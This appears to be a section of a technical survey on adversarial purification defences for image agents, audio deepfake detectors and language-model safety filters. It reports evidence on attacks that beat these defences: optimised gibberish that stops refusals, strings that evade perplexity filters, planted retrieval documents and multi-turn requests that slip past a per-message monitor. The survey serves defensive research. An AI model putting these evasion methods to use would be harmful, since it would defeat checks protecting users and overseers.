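Purification still helps with web pages and audio, though much less once the attacker knows about it. It does little for text, because a harmful request in ordinary language is already in-distribution. Text also can't change by small amounts the way a pixel can. The image tests so far have mostly used single photographs from a known collection, resized to suit the purifier, whereas a web page combines photographs with small print at full resolution.

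### Agents that read web pages

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of a shopping agent, a program that looks at a web page and acts on it. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. It was given a 960-by-540-pixel page with photographs of five products and had to choose the one the user wanted.

The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per colour value. This limit is eight times the usual one, and the changes were visible to people, but two annotators still recognised the products as well as before. Some of the attacks were optimised to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to pictures. With no defence, at least one attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

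The diffusion model accepts only 256-by-256-pixel images, so Lin and colleagues ran it on overlapping tiles of the page. They compared several ways of choosing how much noise to add. The simplest uses one fixed level everywhere. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise in areas that strongly activate the agent's model. SSNI estimates a noise level for each tile, and DiffCAP keeps adding noise until the image's features meet a stopping rule.

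The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. Performance drops on clean pages were measured on 200 pages and attack results on 60, except for SSNI and DiffCAP, which were attacked on only 20.

| Defence | Points of accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy when the attacker does not know the defence | Accuracy when the attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
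| Random noise, no denoising | 3.4 (0.3 to 6.8) | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| Diffusion, fixed level of 0.2 | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.5) | 85.0% (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| DC, four steps | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) | 87.5% (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
| DC, more noise outside the selected areas | 5.3 (1.5 to 9.3) | 89.2% (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |
| SSNI | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) | 45.0% (25.0 to 65.0) | 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) |
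| DiffCAP | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 25.0% (10.0 to 45.0) | 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) |

JPEG's protection came mostly from the attacker's ignorance. DC lost 30 points but stayed far ahead of JPEG at the same clean cost.

The accuracies measured for the diffusion purifiers under adaptive attack are probably too high. On 20 pages, running the attack for 180 steps instead of 60 and adding a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy by another 15.0 points (2.5 to 30.0). In a separate check on ten pages, DC's accuracy was 70% at a budget of 8/255 and 75% at 24/255. This also suggests that the attack had stalled, although the sample is too small to be sure.

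The setting also suited the purifiers, because the product photographs and the diffusion model's training data both came from ImageNet. Photographs from a real shop might resemble that training data less.

Handling resolution badly can outweigh the benefit of the defence. DC's original design shrinks the whole input to 256 by 256 pixels, which increased the drop in clean accuracy on shop pages from 3.0 points to 16.5. On 250 questions about photographs containing text, the drop grew from 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6) to 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0), because shrinking makes small letters illegible. The 4.0-point drop required a vote over 20 purified copies. Averaging the scores of four copies instead gave a drop of 10.8 points.

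The agent's choice depended on a small part of the page. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the requested product's photograph, accuracy fell to 21%, about the same as guessing. A distance measured over the whole page therefore doesn't reliably show whether a purifier has kept what the agent needs.

### Why the overall noise level mattered

An ideal preprocessor would move each input only as far as necessary. DC and SSNI are meant to approximate this by estimating where the input needs noise, or how much. On the shop pages, neither method did better than a fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean inputs by a similar amount.

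When Lin and colleagues removed DC's selection of areas, robust accuracy fell by 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On 273 further pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0). Both intervals include zero. SSNI did worse than a fixed level of 0.175, which reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. On the 60 pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy and the fixed level kept 75.0%, a gap of 18.3 points (8.3 to 30.0).

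SSNI set the noise level too low. It averaged 0.048 on attacked pages. On the standard schedule, that is a standard deviation of about 21/255, only a third of the attacker's limit, while a level of 0.2 would be about 92/255. Smooth changes to a photograph look like ordinary content, so SSNI's estimate for the altered photographs rose by only about 1%.

Results for fixed levels show how strongly the amount of noise affected the outcome:

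| Fixed noise level | Points lost on clean pages | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

These comparisons used attackers who did not know the defence. The adaptive test supports the same conclusion, since DC kept 80.8% with more noise outside the selected areas and 57.5% without the extra noise.

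### Purifying only suspicious audio

An audio deepfake detector classifies a recording as genuine human speech or computer-generated speech. The attacker adds a faint sound to a fake so that the detector classifies it as genuine. The choice of data distribution matters here because, if the distribution contained only genuine speech, an ideal preprocessor would turn every fake into the nearest genuine-sounding recording and erase the evidence that it was fake.

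Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore trained their diffusion model on both genuine and fake speech. The model works on spectrograms, pictures of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Even so, heavy purification can remove the subtle traces of synthesis that a detector relies on, so their defence purifies selectively:

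1. It purifies the recording lightly and measures how much the detector's "genuine" score falls.
2. If the fall is unusually large compared with that for unattacked recordings, it flags the recording and purifies the original strongly.
3. Otherwise it passes the original to the detector unchanged.

In 2017, MagNet similarly compared an input with its reconstruction. The idea is that even light purification disturbs an attack but hardly changes an unattacked recording.

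Kayhan and Yan tested 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speech. Each cell below gives the rate without an attack, then the average over three attacks that ignored the defence:

| Detector | No defence | Purify everything | Purify only flagged recordings |
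|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2%, 52.6% | 4.1%, 8.4% | 1.8%, 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3%, 22.7% | 3.2%, 8.1% | 1.7%, 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2%, 48.7% | 4.5%, 25.2% | 2.8%, 18.8% |

Selective purification did better in every case. It can use a stronger setting because it leaves most clean recordings unchanged. On development data, applying that stronger setting to every recording raised the error rate under all three attacks on all three detectors.

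Most of this advantage disappeared in the adaptive test, which used BPDA and EOT on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. The attacker kept the fall in score just below the threshold, so the defence flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, down from over 90%. For AASIST, the error rate was 25.0% with selective purification and 26.7% when everything was purified, a difference of two recordings in 120. For RawGAT-ST, the rates were 13.3% and 14.2%.

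Simply rounding the sound values gave a lower error rate on AASIST (16.7%) but did worse on RawGAT-ST (20.0%). The true rates for the diffusion defences may well be higher, because BPDA's identity approximation has worked badly against diffusion purifiers for images. Kayhan and Yan also acknowledge that more attack steps or more samples could raise the error rates further.

The defence is also slow. An unattacked recording takes about 8 to 15 seconds on average, depending on the detector, and an attacked one takes 31 to 52 seconds.

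### What does "nearest" mean for words?

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No token lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "bad", so neither an attacker nor a preprocessor can take small steps between them. The distance between two texts could instead be measured by counting changed words, but this is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding one word to "The service was good" gives "The service was not good", which means the opposite. "They looked after us well" means roughly the same thing as the original sentence, even though the two have no words in common.

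The 2ε guarantee fails for text even when the attacker may change only one word. It requires texts with different correct answers to be more than two words apart, but many pairs of ordinary sentences with different answers differ by only one. If the attacker turns one sentence in such a pair into the other, the result is still natural, so an ideal preprocessor would leave it unchanged.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that adding about 20 tokens is enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A program that detects harmful requests may therefore be right to change its answer when those tokens are added.

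Searching for the nearest acceptable text also takes a lot of computation. For a message of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 475 billion ways to replace just two tokens. Developers could instead measure distance between a network's internal representations, but attackers can manipulate those representations, as they can for images.

### Filters for improbable text

Some attacks on language models add a string of gibberish to a request, chosen by a program to stop the model refusing. Such strings are clearly out-of-distribution, and a filter can look for them with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

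perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens) ),

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. A filter that rejects everything above a threshold is a constraint function c based on density, although it blocks the input instead of clamping it.

A perplexity filter works against gibberish when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) measured perplexities from about 6 to 320 for prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests. Most prompts with added gibberish scored above 6,000, but fluent adversarial prompts scored between 12 and 270, so no threshold could separate them from the plain AdvBench prompts.

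An attacker who accounts for the filter can also get past it with an optimised string. Chen and colleagues attacked three language models, each protected by a perplexity filter, and the refusal rate on 50 harmful requests fell to 0% for all three.

Fluent attacks can look more normal than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents that an attacker had planted in collections a language model searches before answering. On two general collections, perplexity separated planted documents from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 54.8% and 76.0%. On financial text the AUROC was only 19.7%, because the planted documents were more predictable than the real ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. Rejecting documents with low perplexity instead would remove the most clearly written genuine ones.

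### Paraphrasing and text diffusion

Paraphrasing is closer to clamping, since a language model replaces the request with another text before the main model receives it. *LLM Security* (2025) explains that the rewrite should keep natural instructions but fail to reproduce an odd sequence of tokens accurately enough for the attack to work. The output is usually fluent, but it isn't guaranteed to be the fluent text closest to the original.

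Text diffusion hides or swaps words instead of adding noise. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps from the surrounding text, and *MaskPure* (2024) does this at random to several copies and takes a vote. DiffuseDef adds noise to a classifier's internal representation of the text and then removes it, which avoids the problem that there are no small steps between words. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that nobody had yet tested these defences with an attack that works back through the purifier, as researchers have done for images.

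Random masking does allow a guarantee. Suppose a defence hides each token with probability β and averages a detector's harmfulness score over many random choices. If the attacker replaces d tokens, the masks cover all of them with probability βᵈ, and the original and the attacked text then look identical. Chen and colleagues show that the average score can therefore fall by at most

1 − βᵈ.

Suppose the average score for the original is 0.95 and the system blocks anything above 0.5. With β = 0.9, five replaced tokens can lower the score by at most 0.41, to 0.54, so the system still blocks the request. With β = 0.3, even one replaced token could in principle lower it to 0.25. A useful guarantee therefore needs a detector that recognises a harmful request from a small fraction of its words. As with randomised smoothing of images, the bound doesn't depend on moving the input toward the data,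 because it holds whatever fills the gaps.

The best guarantees still cover only a few changed tokens. By randomly replacing tokens instead of masking them, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. Under their strongest attack, which added 20 tokens, language models with randomised defences refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests. They regard these refusal rates as loose upper bounds because randomness makes the attack's search harder.

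### Fluent harmful requests

Clamping does not change a harmful request written in fluent, ordinary language, because the request is already in-distribution. A better model of the data distribution would not fix this. An attacked photograph is an original picture plus a perturbation δ that the preprocessor tries to remove, but a harmful request that someone simply writes contains no δ.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this with 100 fluent prompts, most of them from public sources, designed to get harmful answers from six open models. With no defence, four models refused every prompt, while the other two complied with 24 and 56. The table gives the average success rate over the six models:

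| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.33% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% |
| Seven paraphrases and a vote | 16.00% |
| Hide 30% of the words, refill them and vote | 10.66% |

The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records, so its perplexity test can't be the reason for the slightly lower success rate in the table. The records are not 3,000 independent tests, because they came from the same 100 prompts, run with six models and five thresholds.

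Paraphrasing kept the meaning of each request, including the harmful part. The rise from 13.33% to 16.00% is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of protection. Refilling hidden words halved the attack success rate for one model, from 56% to 28%. For another, the rate rose from 24% to 36%, but this rise was not statistically significant. Pratap and colleagues argue that refilling tends to rebuild the request, because the visible 70% of a fluent prompt largely determines the rest.

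The attackers in this study did not adapt to the defences, so attackers who do might succeed more often. Most of the protection came from the models' own training to refuse. But when a harmful task was spread over several messages, all six models failed in some conversations, at rates from 5.0% to 75.7%, even with a monitor checking the conversation after each message. Testing one message at a time is unlikely to detect such an attack when each message is harmless by itself.

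A developer could define in-distribution more narrowly, for example as the questions that customers ask a bank's assistant. Many harmful requests would then be out-of-distribution. However, clamping would turn each one into the nearest banking question, much as it would turn a picture with no digit into a digit, so refusing to answer would make more sense.
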